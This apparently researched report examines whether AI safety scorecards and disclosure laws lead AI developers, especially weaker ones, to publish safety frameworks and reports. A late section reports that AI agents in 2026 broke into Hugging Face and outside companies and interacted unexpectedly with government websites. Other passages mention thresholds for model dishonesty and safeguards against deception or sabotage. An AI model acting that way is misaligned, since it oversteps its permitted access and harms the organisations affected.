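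Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers demand more information because they take on some of a model's risk when they build it into their own products. IBM, for instance, advertises its models by warning that rivals may have trained theirs on pirated data. Bommasani and colleagues give more direct evidence. They report that some developers took part in the 2024 index because customers had asked how transparent their products were. Other developers said they already told customers more than they could tell the public.

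This is one of the better signs that buyers can influence an AI developer's published score. It also suggests another possible reason why low scorers improved in 2024. AI21 Labs and Amazon, the two low scorers that rose most, both sell mainly to businesses. So do IBM and Writer, the only companies that rose in 2025, and neither started with an especially low score. The companies may have responded to their customers' questions more than to a poor rank.

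Business model doesn't fully determine a company's score, since Amazon scored 56 points less than IBM. There are also only four companies in this group, so one unusually open firm can raise the average a lot. Without IBM, the average would be 59. Business customers may also mostly want information about risks to themselves, such as a copyright lawsuit over training data.

### Why large developers score near the middle

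Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, scored between 31 and 46 in 2025. Wan and colleagues infer that major companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to stand out for transparency. If so, publishing scores would push the lowest-scoring large companies to improve to a tolerable level, but no further.

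Amazon fits this account well. In 2023 it scored 12, the lowest score in the history of the index, then rose to 41 the next year and stayed at about that level. Meta fits it badly, because its score fell by almost half and it finished below DeepSeek. xAI, also a large company with its own social network, came last.

The scores could be middling even if none of the companies cared about its rank. Large developers guard details of their training data and computing power, partly because of copyright lawsuits and competition, but they have the staff to write long usage and privacy policies, so they would lose and gain points in similar places. Google openly declined to disclose information on 30 of the 100 items, citing trade secrets and security risks, among other reasons. Those items account for about half of the 59 points it missed, so much of its shortfall must have come from disclosures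 that were missing or too vague.

Stanford University (2025), in its announcement of the results, attributes differences in transparency mainly to how much each company chooses to prioritise it, rather than to industry-wide incentives. The spread of scores supports this. IBM earned all 34 points for information about how it built its model, while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. Strong industry-wide pressure either to disclose or to withhold this information would have narrowed that gap.

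### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute has published four editions of its AI Safety Index. The first, in December 2024, covered six companies. *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post quoting the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, reports that Anthropic received a C and the other five received a D+ or lower, including Meta, which failed. For the second edition, in the summer of 2025, six experts assessed seven companies. The table compares the first edition with the two latest and includes the numerical scores from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) and its successor.

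| Company | December 2024 | December 2025 | July 2026 | Latest change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | −0.01 |
| OpenAI | D+ or lower | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | −0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | D+ or lower | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | −0.07 |
| xAI | D+ or lower | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | −0.52 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D+ or lower | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) | −0.24 |
| Meta | F | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | +0.22 |
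| DeepSeek | – | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | −0.55 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) | −0.11 |
| Mistral | – | – | F (0.33) | – |

As a group, the five companies with the lowest grades in December 2025 had fallen further behind the top three by July 2026, even though regression to the mean would tend to narrow the gap. Meta's grade rose, Alibaba Cloud's stayed the same, and those of Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek fell. The five lost an average of 0.24 points, compared with 0.04 for the top three.

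Letter grades exaggerate some changes and hide others. OpenAI dropped a grade after losing 0.03 points, while Alibaba Cloud kept its grade after losing 0.11. Ranks can also mislead. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that Meta had improved from sixth place to fourth. But Meta would have come fourth even with its old score of 1.10, because xAI and Z.ai had both fallen well below that.

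Meta is still the best example of a weaker developer that rose on this index, from an F to a D+ in a year and a half. It published a safety framework, then a more detailed one, but legal deadlines were also approaching. During part of the same period, its score on the Stanford index fell from 60 to 31. A study of whether public grades improved Meta could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on which scorecard it used.

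The response to easy advice is more discouraging. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute advised DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai to publish a safety framework and a whistleblower policy, among improvements it said companies could make "with relatively modest effort". Seven months later, it gave all three the same advice again. Low scorers may be able to raise their scores easily at first, but these companies evidently did not find it worth doing, at least in the roughly six months before the institute stopped gathering evidence on June 3. A poor grade from an American institute may also matter less to them than the views of Chinese regulators.

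### Changes of graders and indicators

Some of the score changes may come from the graders. Six of the eight experts from December 2025 returned in July 2026, two left and one joined. They choose their own weights within each area, and each grades only some of the areas. If five experts graded every area and one was replaced by someone who marked a full grade lower, every overall score would fall by 0.2 points. Z.ai lost slightly more than that, and xAI and DeepSeek lost much more. But a generally harsher panel should also have lowered the leaders' scores, which hardly changed.

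Grades for risk assessment fell at six of the eight companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, although the institute used the same six indicators as before. The companies may have tested their models less thoroughly, or the experts who graded them may have raised their standards as the models became more capable.

The new indicators don't seem to explain why the low scorers lost points. The Future of Life Institute kept all 35 indicators from the previous edition and added two, on safety incidents and military use. Both are in the "current harms" area, where Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud improved and xAI failed in both editions. xAI lost most of its points in governance and information sharing, and DeepSeek in those two areas and risk assessment.

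### Who answered the survey

xAI and Meta also swapped places as respondents to the institute's survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Z.ai answered in 2025. In 2026, Meta answered and xAI did not, for the first time since the first edition. xAI's grade for information sharing then fell from a C to a D, while Meta's rose from a D- to a D+, its largest gain in any area.

A company gets only a little credit just for answering the questions. If all ten information-sharing indicators counted equally, moving from an F to an A on one of them would add only about 0.07 points to the overall score. The answers probably matter more as evidence for graders on other indicators. For example, sixteen of the questions concern whistleblowing policies. xAI's governance grade fell from a D to an F after it stopped answering, though its treatment of whistleblowers may not have changed.

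Answering isn't enough to protect a grade, since Z.ai answered both times and its grade still fell. Answering is also a weak sign of better practice. The institute called the 2025 responses "a win for transparency" in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), and it listed Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's answers as part of their progress. Those answers do tell the public more, but part of the improvement the index records is cooperation with the index.

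In December 2025, xAI ranked fourth of eight companies on the AI Safety Index and tied for last of 13 on the Stanford index. It had answered the AI Safety Index's survey but had submitted no report to the Stanford index. The indexes also measure different things, so the difference in cooperation may not fully explain the difference in rank. Someone tracking weaker developers over time would have picked xAI based on the Stanford index, but perhaps not based on the AI Safety Index.

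### A publisher that also campaigns

The Future of Life Institute campaigns on AI policy, and some of its indicators reflect its positions. One is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe, and another covers the company's lobbying on safety laws. In 2025, the institute advised OpenAI and Google DeepMind to lobby less against such laws in American states.

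A company's lobbying can affect everyone's safety, so an assessment could reasonably include it. Outside experts assign the grades, and a single indicator has little influence on the overall grade. But the institute chooses the indicators and compiles the evidence the experts read, so a poorly graded company can say it was graded on whether it agrees with the institute's politics. If its staff and investors believe this, the low grade does less damage to its reputation and gives it less reason to improve. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said the first edition was not meant to shame anybody.

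University researchers have such problems too. One leader of the Stanford index helped write the EU's code of practice for AI developers, and a co-author took a job at Google after the 2025 scores were final. Wan and colleagues disclose both. Still, their index is harder to dismiss as opinion, because each point depends on whether a company has published a specific piece of information.

### What company staff said

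Scores alone can't show why a company changed. Ranking Digital Rights, which has graded internet and telephone companies on privacy and freedom of expression since 2015, had an independent evaluator ask companies about their changes. Its *Our Impact* reports that the evaluator interviewed 12 company representatives in the summer of 2018, and that eight said their companies had made changes to match the indicators in the organization's index more closely. Representatives of four companies outside the index said it had influenced them or probably would within three years.

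Kogen (2022) studied how the 2018 index worked by reading the publisher's internal documents and interviewing representatives of 11 companies and 14 civil society groups. According to Bommasani and colleagues, Kogen concluded that the index had a clear influence and that such indexes can be useful to social movements. This suggests that the pressure came from campaigners rather than customers. Ranking Digital Rights says at least ten civil society groups used its data when dealing with governments, companies or the public, and that investors cited its research in a letter to Facebook.

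The interviews are the most direct evidence that a scorecard caused companies to change, but staff who deal with the index may want to please its publisher, and the least cooperative companies were probably the least likely to grant an interview. The interviews with the 12 representatives and Kogen's study concern the same period and a similar number of companies, so they may overlap and shouldn't count as independent confirmation. A company may also match an indicator by writing a new document without changing its practices.

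The published totals provide little information about low scorers. By 2019, 19 of the 22 previously evaluated companies had improved their disclosures or policies. That total includes both strong and weak companies, and a single positive change may have been enough for a company to be counted. Privacy laws were also becoming stricter in some countries at the time.

A few companies have corrected obvious failings. The telecommunications companies Etisalat and Ooredoo had published privacy policies by 2020, after the Ranking Digital Rights index had listed them for years as having none. MTN, another telecommunications company, published its first report on government demands and named Ranking Digital Rights as a source of the standards it followed. If weak AI developers respond as slowly as Etisalat and Ooredoo did, the six months between the latest safety grades and the collection of evidence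 for the next ones would have been too short for a response to show.

An evaluator could ask AI companies the same questions. Meta staff could say whether the company's F in 2024 influenced its decision to publish a fuller safety framework, and xAI staff could say why the company stopped answering the survey. Interviews with companies that fell or dropped out would be especially useful, because a scorecard's publisher has little reason to publicize those cases when describing its impact.

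## What individual developers did after public exposure and under disclosure laws

Dated events at a single company can give slightly better evidence of why it changed than repeated scores do, because a cause has to come before its effect. When journalists or campaigners expose a specific lapse, anyone can check what the developer did next, how soon, and what else was happening at the time.

### Google's late safety report

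At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and other developers promised to assess their models' risks before release and to explain what part outsiders had played in testing. On March 25, 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro with no safety information. *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, by the campaign group PauseAI, gives the dates of what followed. On April 3, a Google manager said the model had no safety report because it was an "experimental" release. On April 9, Fortune (2025) reported that critics saw the missing report as a broken promise. Google published a six-page report on April 16, added a mention of unnamed outside testers on April 28, and published a longer report in June.

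Google may have published the report a week after the press story because of the coverage, but it also moved the model from "experimental" to "preview" on April 16 and may have planned to publish then anyway. Publicity better explains the April 28 addition, because reporters had asked about outside testing and the model had not changed.

*British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reported on August 29 that 60 lawmakers had signed an open letter about the delay. They asked Google to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable and to name its testers. Google replied the same day that it was keeping its promises. It also said that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had tested its models, including Gemini 2.5. Google had previously refused to confirm this, so the letter probably led it to disclose some information.

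Google did better with its next major model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), from November, gives results in five risk areas and summarises outside testers' findings. It doesn't name the testers, which thezvi criticised, but on December 11 Google DeepMind (2025) named three organisations that had tested its models. The letter may have contributed to these improvements, but Google had already published a safety report for another model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, four weeks before the letter. New EU duties also began to apply in August, and Google revised its safety framework in September.

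The improvement didn't last. In February 2026, Google released a much more capable version of Gemini 3 Deep Think with no safety results. According to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Google told critics that its framework didn't require new tests for the upgrade, but that it had run some and would share the results shortly. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complained that companies face scrutiny if they disclose risks but avoid it if they do nothing.

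### xAI's framework and its record

In February 2025, xAI published a draft safety framework and promised a final version by May 10. It missed the deadline, as the watchdog group The Midas Project pointed out at the time (Çelebi, 2025). In July it released Grok 4 without a safety report, although it had made the same promises in Seoul as other leading developers (Fortune, 2025). It published the final framework on August 20, 102 days late (xAI, 2025).

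The framework set a low standard. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* (AI Lab Watch) criticises its main threshold for misalignment, which allowed xAI to release any model that lied less than half the time on one honesty benchmark.

xAI kept to legal deadlines more closely. On December 29, it sued to block a California law that requires AI companies to disclose their training data, according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). Two days later, xAI (2025) issued a new safety framework. Another California law, SB 53, began to require one from large developers the next day. xAI (2026) then updated it on June 30, 2026, using terms from the EU's code of practice, about a month before the European Commission could start enforcing the rules behind the code.

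This timing suggests xAI responded more to law than to criticism. Even the August framework came shortly after the EU's duties began to apply. The company may also have become better organised as it grew, but that wouldn't explain why it issued a framework on the last day before the law took effect.

The harm that xAI's critics had exposed continued. In May 2025, Çelebi mentioned a report that Grok would remove the clothes from photos of women on request. By January 2026, xAI had published two safety frameworks. That month, California opened an investigation into "rampant" nonconsensual sexual images made with Grok, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

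### Meta's framework

Meta published its first safety framework in February 2025, less than two months after it received an F in the AI Safety Index. The grade may have contributed, but a deadline set at the Seoul summit is the likelier cause. Companies there had promised to publish frameworks by the next summit, which took place that February, and xAI's draft appeared at the same time. The Midas Project (2025) still judged that Meta, xAI and Mistral had not fully kept their promises.

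Two months later, Meta released its Llama 4 models with no technical report and a safety report that Nolan describes as about as brief as Google's. Meta therefore disclosed less about its newest models, even though it had disclosed more about its general policy.

By mid-2026, Meta had a more detailed framework. The Future of Life Institute's graders praised its analysis of how a model could cause harm, but found that it did not disclose its danger thresholds and gave the board no power over releases. Legal deadlines could explain this second round of improvement just as well as the F grade could.

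### The break-ins of 2026

After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, it reviewed what else its models had done. A spokesperson says in CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* that the company also strengthened safeguards, notified the affected organisations and published its findings. In late September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites of two US government agencies. Anthropic, Meta and Google in turn acknowledged that their own models had broken into outside companies during tests.

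Publicity may have changed the behaviour of companies nobody had named here, as Johnson found with dangerous workplaces. Once one developer had admitted a break-in, the others had a reason to search their records and may have been less embarrassed to admit what they found. But they also had other reasons to speak, because California requires developers to report serious incidents to the state and the victim of a break-in may go public first.

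Admissions like these are a poor measure of which developers are weakest. A company that runs few hacking tests, or keeps bad records of them, will have less to admit. If the public treats every admission as a failure, the companies that look hardest for problems will suffer most.

### Why a few cases can't show how often exposure works

These cases suggest that publicity can get a company to publish a missing document, sometimes within days. They can't show how often this happens, because they aren't a random sample. DeepMind is based in London, which made it a natural target for British lawmakers, while Meta and xAI already had poor reputations for safety and perhaps less to lose.

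Successful campaigns also get more attention than failed ones. Suppose watchdogs expose lapses at 20 companies, and six correct them. Journalists cover five of those six companies but only two of the 14 that did nothing. A reader who found these seven cases would conclude that 71% of exposed companies correct their lapses, when the real figure is 30%. Researchers could avoid this bias by listing every public complaint as it appears and checking each one after, say, six months. They would still need comparable lapses that nobody exposed to learn how many companies would have acted anyway.

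### What one round of scores can show

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) avoided the problem of selective attention by scoring all 16 companies that had made eight voluntary commitments to the US government in 2023 and 2024. It divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items. A company earned a point if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the item described.

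The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83% (25 items), and Apple lowest, at 13% (four items). The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%.

A single round of scoring like this can show which promises companies neglect and provide a baseline for later comparisons. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but the average score for protecting models' parameters from theft was only 17%.

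Wang and colleagues' study can't show whether the promises changed anything, because nobody scored the companies before they signed. OpenAI might have scored nearly 83% in early 2023, or only 50%. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. The extra two months probably don't explain the gap, since both groups had more than 15 months to act. Wang and colleagues think the first group's practices already matched the commitments better.

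The scores are also an imperfect measure of whether companies kept their commitments. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish information, so a company could have kept the others without earning a point. The eight companies whose models don't produce sound or images automatically received full marks on the four items about labelling AI-made sound and images. Those items are worth 13% of the total, as much as Apple's entire score. Apple does have such models and earned none of the four, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

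The two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of the items, so small differences between companies mean little. A second round using the same 30 items would be more informative than a more elaborate first round, particularly about the ten companies that are outside the industry forum and that few other scorecards follow.

### Weaker pledges to pause

Leading developers weakened some of their most important promises while outsiders were grading them. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold. Anthropic had replaced its commitment with one to consider a pause, depending on what competitors were doing. OpenAI's revised framework lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors. Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled the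 pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework.

We would expect this if a company that stops to test loses customers to one that doesn't. Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause. But all three want other companies to stop at the same time, and none has promised to stop first.

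Public grading did not prevent this retreat and may hardly have penalised it. Anthropic's overall score on the AI Safety Index barely moved in the next edition. The graders severely criticised the change, so they may have offset it with credit for improvements elsewhere. Even so, the index gives a company little reason to honour a central promise if the company can rewrite it and keep the top grade.

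Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at companies. He is in a position to know, but he has an interest in the index's success.

The retreat also matters for weaker developers, since one hope is that they can copy the leaders. A company that used the leading frameworks as a template in 2026 would have copied weaker promises than in 2024.

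### What the laws make public

Companies could break their voluntary promises without legal consequences until California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. The law requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and prohibits misleading statements about compliance. A developer must also publish a report before releasing a new frontier model. JD Supra's *California SB 53* explains that companies may remove trade secrets and security details, but must describe the kind of information they removed and keep the full version for five years.

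The full requirements apply only to developers that exceed California's training threshold and have annual revenue above $500 million, according to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimated that they covered five to eight companies.

New York and the EU also combine public documents with confidential ones. The table simplifies the rules for large developers.

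| Rules | Public | Sent to an authority | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Safety framework and a report on each new frontier model | Serious incidents and summaries of risks from internal use | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California | Similar, with less time to report an incident | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to manage risk | Full framework, full model reports and serious incidents | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |

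Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Signing the EU code is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties are mandatory, and the code is one way to meet them.

A document that goes only to a regulator works like a private score backed by the threat of a penalty. The EU relies on such documents more than California does. Mistral, for example, signed the EU code but had no published safety framework in mid-2026. It may have sent one to the European Commission, so its practices could be better than its public record suggests.

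### Did weaker developers publish more as deadlines approached?

Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that Anthropic was the first major developer to explain how it would comply with SB 53, on December 19. xAI, which had a much lower safety grade, followed 12 days later.

Voluntary promises had achieved less. Twenty companies had agreed to the Seoul commitments by December 2025, but METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted only 12 companies with a published safety policy. At least eight of the 20 had therefore still not published one about ten months after the deadline.

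Comparing low scorers gives some idea of whether law or publicity mattered more. Meta, xAI, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud all received poor grades on the same public scorecard in December 2025. By the following summer, Meta and xAI had updated their frameworks, while the three Chinese companies still had none. Meta and xAI are American companies that California can easily take to court.

An important weakness of the comparison is that Meta and xAI both published their first frameworks before California passed SB 53 in September 2025, so the law can explain their updates but not why they had frameworks to begin with. Both companies also face American journalists, employees and campaigners, who may care more about these documents than their counterparts in China do.

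A legal duty can also make companies more careful about what they promise. According to TensorFeed, Anthropic and OpenAI now each keep a voluntary safety policy, which they can revise whenever they like, and a separate safety document to comply with the law. They can put their more ambitious promises in the voluntary policy.

### Enforcement so far

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated as a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI's own framework required extra safeguards against such a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that the company hadn't applied them. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, and that it needed the safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods. Its tests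 suggested the model couldn't, though it admitted it had no definitive way to measure this. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported that the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

If OpenAI's defence works, companies will have a reason to write vague frameworks, because a developer that promises to "consider appropriate measures" is much less likely to break the law than one that promises to stop at a precise threshold.

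California has taken stronger action over the Hugging Face break-in. It served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September and sued the company on November 15. According to the California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the necessary safeguards and monitoring. No court has yet ruled on this claim. Neither dispute seems to have led to a fine under SB 53 by mid-November.

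OpenAI had the second-best grade on the AI Safety Index, so the lawsuit doesn't show that regulators concentrate on the weakest developers. California's investigation of Grok involved a low scorer, but it began with reports of harm rather than a poor grade or a missing document. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects California's choices to influence AI governance elsewhere. For weaker developers, the more relevant choice may be whether the state acts before anyone is hurt when a company publishes a late or empty report.
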